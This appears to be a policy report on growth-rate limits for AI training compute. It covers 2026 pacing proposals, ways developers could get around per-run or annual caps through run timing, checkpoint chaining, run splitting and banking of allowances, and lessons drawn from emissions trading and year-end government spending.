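# Gaming and Verifying Limits on the Growth Rate of AI

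## What a growth-rate limit on AI is and how it differs from a fixed threshold

A growth-rate limit on artificial intelligence is a rule that caps how much a measured quantity may rise from one period to the next. The quantity is usually the computing power, or compute, that a company uses to train AI models. For example, a government might let a developer use at most 50% more compute this year than last. A fixed compute threshold, which is more familiar, applies once the compute used to train a single model passes a set number of operations. The rule may require the developer to report or test a model that passes the threshold, or it may forbid passing it.

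No binding growth-rate limit on AI appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Some of the proposals for one come from the heads of companies it would bind, and other fields have long used rules with a similar structure.

A growth-rate limit delays when a developer can reach a given amount of compute but doesn't rule that amount out. If a developer's compute grows by 50% a year, it passes ten times its starting level in the sixth year and a hundred times in the twelfth. A prohibition at a fixed threshold rules out any amount above the threshold, but the developer can grow as fast as its money and chips allow below it.

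### Training, and what counts as compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using thousands of specialised chips working together, until the model performs well on its training data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. A training run is one stretch of that work, from a starting set of weights to a final one. During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly to guard against hardware failure. A developer can resume training from a checkpoint the next day or two years later.

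According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, developers usually first train a large model to predict a very large body of data, which is called pre-training, and then apply other methods to draw out particular abilities. Training in this later stage is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which rewards reinforce the model's successful attempts at a task. OpenAI adds that progress in algorithms can blur the boundary between the phases. This makes it harder to apply any rule that counts one phase and exempts the other.

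Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a further complication. The second model can be far more capable than its own training compute would suggest, and its total excludes the operations used to train the first model unless the rule adds them. The two models may also belong to different companies. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has backed measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

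### Four choices in every limit

Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute in year 0, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP, and regulators permit 50% growth a year. The developer's allowance, meaning the compute it may use in a given year, is then 150 units in year 1, 225 in year 2 and 337.5 in year 3, or 712.5 units over the three years. The figures keep the arithmetic simple and don't come from an actual proposal.

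Even this small example contains four decisions, and whoever writes a growth-rate limit has to make all of them.

A growth-rate limit must first specify which quantity it limits. Training compute is attractive because chips are physical objects and their operations are in principle countable. But people worry about capability, and compute is only one input to it. A better algorithm produces a more capable model from the same number of operations. A rule could cover all of a company's research computing, including experiments that never become a product. It could also use a more direct measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

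The baseline is the starting quantity from which regulators calculate permitted growth. In the example, it is the 100 units of year 0. Every later allowance scales with it, so a recorded baseline of 120 units would give allowances of 180, 270 and 405 units for years 1 to 3. Overstating the baseline by 20 units would therefore raise the year 3 allowance by 67.5 units.

The accounting period is the span over which a regulator adds up use and compares it with the allowance. Its length changes the total allowed. Suppose the regulator counts by quarter and keeps the same annual rate, which is about 10.7% growth per quarter. If the developer spread its 100 baseline units evenly, 25 to a quarter, its quarterly allowances in year 1 are roughly 27.7, 30.6, 33.9 and 37.5 units. They add up to about 130, compared with 150 under annual accounting. A shorter period also forces the developer to spread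 out computing that it could otherwise do in one burst.

Finally, a limit can apply to a training run, a model, a company or a country. A developer that does two training runs of 120 units each in year 1 complies with a limit of 150 units per run but breaks a limit of 150 units per company. If the limit applies to a country, the government still has to divide the national allowance among its companies, and a start-up with no history has no obvious claim to a share.

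### A schedule, a developer's own past, or the frontier

Growth-rate limits come in three forms, which behave alike only while everyone uses exactly what the rule permits.

A calendar schedule raises the allowance by date, regardless of how much any developer used. The allowance in year t is 100 × 1.5^t units, so a regulator can publish every year's allowance in advance. A limit tied to a developer's own past use allows each developer 1.5 times what it used the year before. A limit tied to the industry frontier allows every developer 1.5 times what the largest developer used the year before.

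Now suppose that the developer in the example uses only 120 of its 150 units in year 1, while the largest company in the industry uses 300. The developer's allowance for year 2 depends heavily on the form of the limit:

| Form of limit | Allowance in year 2 | Past use that the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar schedule | 225 units | None, once the baseline is settled |
| Developer's own past use | 180 units | This developer's total for year 1 |
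| Industry frontier | 450 units | The largest developer's total for year 1 |

All three forms require the regulator to measure present use, but they differ in how much it must know about the past. The calendar schedule requires at most one historical figure per developer, and none if the same schedule applies to everyone. A limit based on a developer's own past use requires a new, trustworthy total from every developer every year, because each year's total is the next year's baseline. Under the frontier form, a follower's own history is irrelevant, but the regulator has to measure every company that might be the largest. For the largest company, the frontier form is the same as a limit based on its own past use.

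The choice also determines whether companies that are behind may catch up. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong essay about an enforceable pause in AI development, mentions two ways to freeze progress at the current frontier. One holds each company at its present level of capability, and the other lets laggards rise to the leader's level but no further. These are the own-past-use and frontier forms with permitted growth set to zero. The first preserves the current ranking of companies, while the second still allows a good deal of growth.

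A calendar schedule limits how fast the ceiling rises but does not strictly limit any one developer's growth. A company that used 10 units in year 1 may use 225 in year 2, a rise of more than twentyfold.

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), is the most careful formal treatment of speed limits, and it shares this feature. It models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot reverse what it has done. Nobody knows at the outset whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, but both scaling up and waiting provide information. The firm may know more than the regulator, and its incentives favor risk because it may capture an outsized share of the gains or escape part of the harm.

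In this model, a speed limit is a sequence of caps, one for each date, that never fall. The firm pays no penalty at or below the current cap and an infinite penalty above it. The regulator sets each cap at the level to which it would have scaled the technology itself, given what it knows by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might privately learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. Their intuition is that a firm stays below the cap because it has received bad news or wants to keep its options open in case bad news comes, and that a firm that leans toward risk will not hold back more than society would want. They also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it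 halfway.

The paper's cap changes with the date and with new information. Of the three forms, it is closest to a calendar schedule that the regulator revises as it learns, because it isn't set as a multiple of what the firm did last year. To enforce it, the regulator needs to know only the firm's current level, not how the firm got there. The result supports speed limits over a single cap on levels, but it applies more narrowly than the title suggests. The penalty in the model depends on the level the firm has actually reached, which assumes that the regulator can always observe that level correctly. The model therefore doesn't cover a firm that misreports its compute or moves it to where nobody counts it.

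A fixed threshold is counted differently from all three forms. Suppose the threshold is 100 units per model and the annual company allowance is 150 units. A developer that trains three separate models of 60 units each in year 1 never reaches the threshold, but its total of 180 units exceeds the allowance. A developer that trains only one model, of 140 units, exceeds the threshold but stays within the allowance. To check the threshold, an auditor has to establish what went into one model, including any earlier checkpoint it started from. To check the allowance, the auditor has to establish everything the developer's chips did during the year, including abandoned runs and small experiments.

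### Operations per second

Some authors instead use "rate limit" to mean a cap on the number of operations that a chip or cluster of chips may perform per second. The two meanings are easy to confuse because FLOP (a quantity of work) and FLOP per second (a speed) look almost the same in writing.

A cluster that runs without interruption at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second completes 100 units in a year. If a rule caps the cluster at that speed, it can complete no more than 100 units in any later year, so its annual output cannot grow. A developer with two such clusters can still do twice the work unless the rule also limits the number of clusters. A cluster that runs at double the speed for half the year also completes 100 units, so it complies with an annual allowance of 100 but breaks the speed cap. An inspector can in principle check a speed cap by examining the hardware as it stands,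 whereas checking an annual allowance requires a record of what the chips did during the year. "Growth-rate limit" here always means a cap on the rise from one period to the next.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

The idea moved from theory into politics in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

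In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he and others call recursive self-improvement, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, and conceded that some forms of coordination in the second are legally difficult and will require government support. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, the essay also raised a possible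 "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks.

President Trump rejected the calls for an AI slowdown within days, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as too divided to act. In November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). After the trip he said that he and President Xi of China had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no specifics (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026), and nothing he described amounts to a limit on growth.

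"Pacing" has no agreed meaning. IFP, a US think tank, calls the term vague and would define it through thresholds, by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and changing companies' incentives once they cross that line. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses pacing to mean control over when AIs above a specified capability appear in a given jurisdiction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, and safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. These proposals are closer to thresholds than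 to growth-rate limits, except for OpenAI's evolving limits, whose rate of change nobody has specified.

The closest thing to a working speed limit on AI is a voluntary one that Anthropic adopted at the end of November, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits among five principles for a future law. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For the law itself he suggested 60 to 90 days, Common Dreams reported, and he also delayed the pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models but doesn't limit how much compute or capability each generation may add. If each model had to wait 14 days before it helped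 to build the next, and the building itself took no time, up to 26 generations could still follow one another in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six could.

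## The 0.2 orders of magnitude a year target: splitting and timing training runs

Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo modeled the proposal on the 2°C target of the Paris climate agreement, a number that people could support together before they agreed on a policy or even on a reason. Nardo suggested no enforcer or penalty but did give a figure for every year, which makes the proposal convenient for testing how a developer could get around a cap on training runs that rises each year.

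A target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year lets the largest permitted training run grow by about 58.5% a year, a factor of 10^0.2. At that rate it doubles every 18 months and grows a hundredfold in a decade. The cap in year Y is 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP, which is 10^24 in 2022, 6.31 × 10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and about 4 × 10^29 in 2050.

Nardo fixed the starting point at 1 January 2022 because a schedule that started from the frontier on the day of the negotiation would give anyone who wanted a looser cap a reason to stall. A commenter replied that a starting point behind the frontier made adoption much less likely, because companies without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029.

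That year comes from Nardo's worked example. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the post, the target would have delayed the release until 29 March 2029. The calculation assumes a cap that rises a little every day, but the post also has a table with one cap for each calendar year. The table's cap for 2029 is 2.51 × 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 exceeds, so under the yearly caps OpenAI would have had to wait until January 2030, nine months later.

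Training compute has grown much faster than the target allows. Nardo put the trend at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, based on a chart by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, now puts it at 0.7, or a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap between frontier training compute and the target grows by a factor of about 3.2 each year. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 79 times the target's cap for 2026, and the schedule wouldn't permit a run of that size until the middle of 2035.

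The target applies to "training runs", but how to measure them was deliberately left open. Nardo suggested an "effective training footprint" as a likely measure, which counts all the FLOP spent on a model since its weights were random, including the FLOP spent on any earlier model it started from. A cap on that footprint already blocks the splitting trick described below. The trick works under the simpler reading, in which a regulator checks each run separately.

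### Which date a run counts on

Suppose a regulator applies the caps from the earlier example (150, 225 and 337.5 units for years 1 to 3) to each training run instead of to a company's total for the year. Large runs take months, so the regulator has to decide which year's cap applies to a run that starts in one year and ends in the next.

Most large training runs may soon extend from one calendar year into the next. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and that frontier runs would reach this length around 2027. A nine-month run that starts on a random day has a 75% chance of running past 31 December.

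If a run counts toward the year in which it starts, a developer that waits from 31 December to 1 January may use 225 units instead of 150. This is hard to call evasion, since all the operations take place in year 2. The main effect is that everyone starts large runs in January. Better algorithms partly offset the delay, since Epoch AI estimates that they improve about threefold a year, so a later run gets more out of each operation.

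An end-date rule is much easier to abuse. The developer can do 224 units of work by 31 December of year 1, leave the run open and finish the last unit in January. The 225-unit cap then applies, although the developer did nearly all the computing under a cap of 150. If the developer holds the run open over a second New Year, the cap rises to 337.5. Meanwhile, it can sell access to a checkpoint from the unfinished run, unless the rule treats deployment as the end of the run.

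Day-by-day counting is the loosest method if done carelessly, even though it sounds stricter. If the regulator compares the part of the run done in each calendar year with that year's cap, a run that crosses New Year gets two caps, so the developer can do 150 units in December and 225 in January.

| How the regulator dates a run | What the developer does | Largest run around the first New Year |
|---|---|---|
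| Start date | Waits until 1 January to start | 225 units, all in year 2 |
| End date | Keeps the run open past 31 December | 225 units, nearly all in year 1 |
| Each year's part separately | Uses the full cap on both sides of New Year | 375 units |

The developer also has some freedom over what to call the start and end of a run. Engineers often plan a run's length in advance because they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as the planned end approaches, but they don't have to if the learning rate is constant. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), researchers kept the rate constant while training models on long texts, and used checkpoints from a single run as the results of many training budgets. They fitted a formula to these results, and it still predicted the model's error accurately when one run continued to about 100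 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than eight times the largest budget used to fit it. Such a run has no fixed end. Epoch AI also thinks that developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a run, so a developer could train a model slowly in the autumn and speed up once the cap has risen.

The jump at New Year is easy to remove by raising the cap daily, as in the GPT-4 calculation. Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is about 0.13% a day, so delaying a run by one day raises its cap by 0.13% instead of 58.5%. Under an end-date rule, though, holding a run open for 90 days still raises its cap by 12%.

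Pro-rating deals with this if the regulator does it by operations, so that each operation uses up a share of the cap in force on the day it is performed. A run that does 75 units in December has used half of its year 1 cap of 150. It may still use half of the year 2 cap of 225, which is 112.5 units, for a total of 187.5. If the regulator instead averaged the caps by the number of days the run spends in each year, a developer could raise its cap from 150 to about 206 units by doing all its work from October to December and leaving the run nearly idle for the next nine months. Idling gains the developer nothing when the regulator pro-rates by operations.

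The other solution is a rolling window, in which the regulator adds up each day what the run has used over the previous twelve months and compares the sum with that day's cap. A run that has used 200 units by 31 December breaks the rule on that day, even if it continues into the next year. A run that has used 150 can add 75 in January, since the cap is then 225. The drawback is that the regulator needs dated records of computing through the year, while an annual count needs only one total.

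### A chain of runs

None of these dating rules stops a developer from ending a run properly and starting another from its last checkpoint. In the example, the developer trains a model with 150 units in year 1, then resumes from the latest final checkpoint with 225 units in year 2 and 337.5 in year 3. Each run complies, but the final model has received 712.5 units of training, 2.1 times the cap of 337.5.

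The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let C be this year's cap and g the permitted growth, so that last year's cap was C/(1+g) and the one before it C/(1+g)^2. If the developer has trained up to the cap every year, the latest model contains

C × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)^2 + …]

The terms in the bracket form a geometric series, each 1/(1+g) times the one before. If the series never ended, it would add up to (1+g)/g. After n runs the sum is (1+g)/g × [1 − 1/(1+g)^n], which gives the 2.1 above for three runs at 50%.

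| Permitted growth a year | 3 annual runs | 5 annual runs | 10 annual runs | Upper limit, (1+g)/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 2.0 times the cap | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 11 |

A chain resembles saving unused allowance for a later year, except that the developer uses every cap in full and stores the result in the weights. The developer needs nobody's permission to do this. In the long run the chained model grows no faster than the rule permits, because the multiple levels off, but in the first few years it grows much faster. At 50% permitted growth, the model's total rises from 150 to 375 units in year 2, an increase of 150%, and by another 90% in year 3.

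Limits that allow slower growth are easier to defeat this way because the old caps are nearly as large as the new one. At 10% growth a year, last year's run adds 91% of this year's cap, and a run from five years ago still adds 62%. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the figures are 63% and 10%. If no growth is permitted, a chain of n runs adds up to n times the cap, so the total has no upper limit.

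A slow limit still allows less compute in absolute terms than a fast one with the same starting point, but chaining removes the delay it was meant to create. After ten years of chaining at 10% a year, the model has been trained with as much compute as the limit would allow in a single run 20 years later. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of chaining puts the developer only about two years ahead.

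All of this assumes one run a year, which a pure per-run cap doesn't require. Four full runs in each of the three years would give a model with 2,850 units, 8.4 times the year 3 cap. A developer could divide Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP into 80 runs, each within the target's cap for 2026, by doing one every four or five days for a year. The number of runs then depends only on how many chips the developer has, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, faster than the cap.

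### How well an old checkpoint takes more training

Developers already build new models by further training existing ones, for ordinary commercial reasons. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, then built its own model from K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

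K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters (its individual weights) for each token. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, training on Moonshot's 15 trillion tokens took around 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the target's cap for 2026. A regulator who looked at each run separately would not count K2's compute against Moonshot or K2.5's compute against Cursor.

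Cursor reports that the model's error on the company's own code fell steadily throughout the extra pre-training. In a test on a smaller model, more of this pre-training also improved the results of later reinforcement learning. So chaining at least a few runs is practical at large scale. These results don't show whether a chained model is as good as one trained in a single run with the same total compute, and most of the evidence on that comes from much smaller models.

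The most direct evidence is by Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. In more than 450 runs, they trained models of up to a billion parameters in two stages and measured the error, L, after the second. Their results fit the formula

L = A × D1^(−a1) × D2^(−a2 + a3 × log D1) + E

where D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the two stages and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the second a better starting point. But it also weakens the exponent on D2, so the error falls more slowly as the second stage gets longer. The same formula fitted best when they mixed old data into the second stage, and when they resumed from a checkpoint taken before the learning rate had fallen.

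The effect was stronger when Liew and Kato enlarged the model between stages, which a developer would probably want to do in a chain that lasts for years. When they doubled the size of a half-billion-parameter model, it did better than a billion-parameter model trained from scratch after a short second stage, but worse after a long one. A developer under a per-run cap faces the same choice between starting from scratch and continuing from an earlier model, with each run at the cap. This evidence suggests that chaining helps when the cap is small for the size of the model, but stops helping when the cap is large. The formula also predicts that models with a shorter first stage eventually overtake those with a longer one, but the measurements were too noisy to confirm it.

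A developer could keep the model the same size and use all the additional compute to train on more tokens. Five annual runs growing at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add up to 15 times the compute of the first. If the first run used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio often recommended for efficient training, the chain would end at about 310 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The chain's ratio is therefore well within what developers already use, although a larger model would make better use of the same compute.

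Other work suggests that longer pre-training can do damage that appears only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pre-training always performed better. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% lower on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They didn't find this drop in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

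Larger models seem to develop the problem later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly, but the larger ones held out longer. Extrapolating from their largest model, which had 314 million parameters, puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For 100 billion parameters, their formula gives about 81 trillion tokens, enough for five stages as long as Moonshot's, but that is far outside the range they tested. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate again and replaying old data can also help, bringing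 continued training close to the performance of training from scratch.

Old compute also loses value because methods improve. Suppose that existing weights could not benefit from any of the threefold annual improvement in algorithms. An operation from last year would then be worth a third of one performed today, and one from the year before a ninth. The upper limits in the table would fall from 2.7, 3 and 11 times the cap to about 1.3, 1.3 and 1.4. That assumption is too pessimistic, since a developer can apply better data and better post-training to an old model. Even so, the raw multiples probably overstate the gain in capability, especially for slow limits. Total compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models, despite its record amount of pre-training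 data.

These losses matter much less to a developer that splits one run into many within a year. If the developer saves the full state of the training process and resumes a minute later with the same data and settings, it has in effect trained without a break. The 80-run version of Grok 4 would be about as good as the original.

### Longer windows and whole-chain counting

To stop splitting within a year, the regulator can add up all the runs that go into a model, or all of a company's runs. This limits the developer to one cap's worth of training a year. It doesn't stop the annual chain, and neither does a twelve-month rolling window, because last year's run is no longer counted by the time this year's is complete.

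A longer window reduces how far a chain can exceed the cap. If all the training that went into a model over the last k years must fit within the current cap, a chain can reach at most 1/(1 − (1+g)^(−k)) times the cap, which is (1+g)/g when k = 1. A three-year window reduces this maximum from 2.7 to 1.3 times the cap at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and from 3 to 1.4 at 50% growth. At 10% growth, the same window only reduces it from 11 to 4, and the regulator would need a window of 14 or 15 years to reach 1.3, so slower growth limits require records that go back further.

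Counting the whole chain as one model closes the gap completely. Nardo's footprint does this, and EU and US legal rules include versions of it. But this approach leaves little room for improving an existing model. A developer that used its full 150 units in year 1 could add only 75 in year 2 and 112.5 in year 3. If the cap grows by a fraction g each year, such a developer can add at most g/(1+g) of the current cap, which is 37% at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and 9% at 10% growth. A new model gets the whole cap, so developers would have a reason to start from scratch more often.

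Developers would also have a reason to use distillation, since a student model's total usually leaves out its teacher's compute. Nardo's explicitly incomplete list of what to include covers inherited weights and merged models but not training on another model's outputs. One commenter proposed limiting the yearly gain on a basket of benchmarks instead, which would in principle catch a capable model however it was made. The same commenter later objected that developers would branch out into problems the basket didn't cover.

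Whole-chain counting also depends on figures from other companies. To count Composer 2, an auditor needs Moonshot's totals for K2 and K2.5 as well as Cursor's own. Whole-chain counting also assigns large totals to people who add little compute themselves. Epoch AI leaves variants and fine-tunes of Llama-3.1 405B out of its count of models above 10^25 FLOP, which is sensible for a list of large training efforts. A regulator who counts whole chains would have to include them, so anyone who fine-tuned such a model even briefly would exceed the target's cap for 2026. The regulator could exempt small additions, say those below 1% of the original compute, but would still have to keep a running sum of them, because a hundred additions of about 1% would double the total.

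## Emissions trading: saving and borrowing annual allowances

A developer can carry last year's compute forward in a model's weights by chaining training runs. It could achieve something similar with less effort if the rules let it save its unused allowance. Pollution regulators call this "banking", and they call it "borrowing" when a company uses part of a later year's allowance now. Pollution markets have tried both on a large scale.

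In emissions trading, a government issues a limited number of allowances each year, and a company must hand in one for every ton of a pollutant it emits. The company can sell allowances it doesn't need or buy more from other companies.

### Why companies save and borrow

Suppose an allowance costs $100 today and the interest rate is 5%. Saving it for a year is a good investment only if the company expects the price to rise above $105. If companies expect $120, they pollute less now and save allowances, which raises today's price and lowers next year's expected price until the difference is about 5%. If they expect only $102, they prefer to delay paying for pollution cuts, so they borrow from future years' allowances if the rules let them.

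*A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) uses a general mathematical model to show that companies meet an overall emissions limit at the lowest combined cost if they can move allowances freely between years as well as trade them with one another. The result accounts for the cost of cutting pollution but not for when the pollution does its harm.

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that companies free to shift emissions between years would in many cases pollute more early on, and less later, than would be best for society. The main reason is interest, because a cut costs a company less in today's money if it can be postponed. Kling and Rubin proposed a "modified banking" system in which a ton this year does not exchange for exactly a ton next year. Savers earn interest in allowances under such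 a system, and borrowers return more than they used, as Alberola and Chevallier (2007) explain in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*.

### Sulphur dioxide: a large bank, used slowly

The US Acid Rain Program has limited sulphur dioxide from power plants since 1995. It lets companies save allowances for later years but not borrow from future years. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered only large generating units with high emissions. The second phase added most other fossil-fuel units and allowed less than half as much sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel energy. Companies therefore knew years ahead that allowances would become scarcer.

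Companies saved more allowances than most forecasters had expected. Ellerman and Montero (2005), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*, report that companies saved 11.65 million of the 38.1 million allowances issued in the first phase, or about 30%. Forecasts had ranged from 2 to 15 million. Companies cut emissions by about 21 million tons over the five years, when the limit required a cut of only 10 million.

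Companies then drew down the bank slowly, using 1.25 million allowances in 2000, 1.06 million in 2001 and 0.90 million in 2002. (These figures total 3.2 million, although the paper's text gives 3.7 million.) Ellerman and Montero compared this record with a model of companies that minimise their costs over time. With a real interest rate of 4%, the model closely matched the growth of the bank up to 1999, but it predicted faster use afterwards, starting with 1.71 million in 2000. The likely reason is that companies had come to expect allowances to be worth more, partly because Congress was considering a much lower limit.

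Ellerman and Montero (2007) concluded that the program gave no support to the common fear that companies would use their saved permits all at once and cause a spike in emissions.

This is the best evidence against worrying about saved compute, but it applies poorly to AI. A power company has little to gain from emitting five times as much in one year. Without any limit, the plants would have emitted around 16 million tons a year in the mid-1990s. The average second-phase limit was 9.4 million, so even if every company had used its saved allowances as fast as it could, emissions would have stayed below twice the limit. An AI developer's only natural limits are its chips and money, and it may gain more from one very large model than from several smaller ones.

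### Carbon: allowances that expired

The European Union's carbon market began with a trial period from 2005 to 2007. Companies could save and borrow allowances within those three years but could not carry them into the next period, which ran from 2008 to 2012. According to Alberola and Chevallier, governments prevented this because a large stock of old allowances would have made it harder for countries to meet their targets under the Kyoto climate treaty, which applied from 2008. They also say governments couldn't predict how large the stock would be. France and Poland at first planned to allow carry-over but dropped the plan.

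An allowance for one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €8 at the start of 2005 and more than €30 in April 2006. Then several governments published their emissions for 2005, which showed that companies had received about 4% more allowances than they needed that year. Within a week, according to *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, trial-period allowances fell to about €15, while allowances for the next period fell only to about €20. According to the French think tank Ifri, trial-period allowances fell below 20 cents in 2007. Allowances for the next period still cost around €20. The prices could differ this much because companies couldn't exchange one kind of allowance for the other, even though both covered a tonne of the same gas.

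Expiry contributed to the collapse, but governments had also issued too many allowances. If they had issued too few, the same rule would have pushed the price up sharply as the deadline approached. With no link to the next period, the market was almost certain to end with a surplus or a shortage.

Because the allowances expired, however, the governments' mistake did not carry over into the next period. The EU later let companies carry allowances from the 2008–2012 period into the one after it. The economic crisis had reduced emissions, and the environmental group EDF (2015) puts the surplus in January 2013 at 2.1 billion allowances. In 2019 it was still about 1.39 billion, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)740* (2020). A regulator unsure whether it has set compute allowances correctly has a good reason to let them expire, because banking would preserve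 any error for years.

### The last week of the fiscal year

The holder of an allowance that is about to expire loses nothing by using it up. Many US government agencies have a similar incentive to spend, because they lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year.

Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined federal contracts from 2004 to 2009 in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. They explain that an agency doesn't know what it will need later in the year, so it holds money back, and if no need arises it spends the remainder in a hurry.

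A spike alone doesn't prove waste, since an agency might simply prefer to sign good contracts in September, so Liebman and Mahoney examined quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value on the rating scale. The Department of Justice, the one agency that could keep unused technology funds for the following year, had neither a year-end spike in this spending nor a drop in quality. This result fits their explanation, though one department is a small comparison group and may differ from the others in other ways. In their model of agency spending, letting agencies keep unused money raised the value of their spending by up to 13%, and partial versions of this policy achieved much of that gain.

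A developer with 50 units left in December would have a similar incentive to start training runs it would otherwise skip. The effect would probably be weaker than in government, since the developer has to pay for electricity and could use the same chips to serve customers. Some of the operations would still be useful, because the developer could keep the resulting data and checkpoints for next year. If its next limit depended on this year's use, it would also get a larger allowance.

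### A fivefold jump under a 50% limit

The calendar schedule in the earlier example allows 150, 225 and 337.5 units in years 1 to 3. Suppose the developer uses 100 units in each of the first two years and may save the rest. It saves 50 units in year 1 and 125 in year 2, so in year 3 it may use 337.5 + 50 + 125 = 512.5 units. That is more than five times its use in year 2, under a rule that is supposed to limit growth to 50% a year.

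Banking causes only part of this. A calendar schedule would let the developer jump from 100 to 337.5 units even without banking. If the limit were instead based on the developer's own past use, its allowance would be 150 units in each of the three years. It would save 100 units over the first two years and could use 250 in year 3.

If the developer used none of its allowance for many years, its total would approach 3 times the current allowance at 50% growth, the same upper limit as for a chain of annual training runs. Saved allowance is more useful than an old checkpoint, however, because the developer can use all of it in one run with its newest methods.

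Trading allows larger jumps. If four other developers in the same position sold their saved allowances to the first, it could use 1,212.5 units in year 3, about twelve times its use in year 2.

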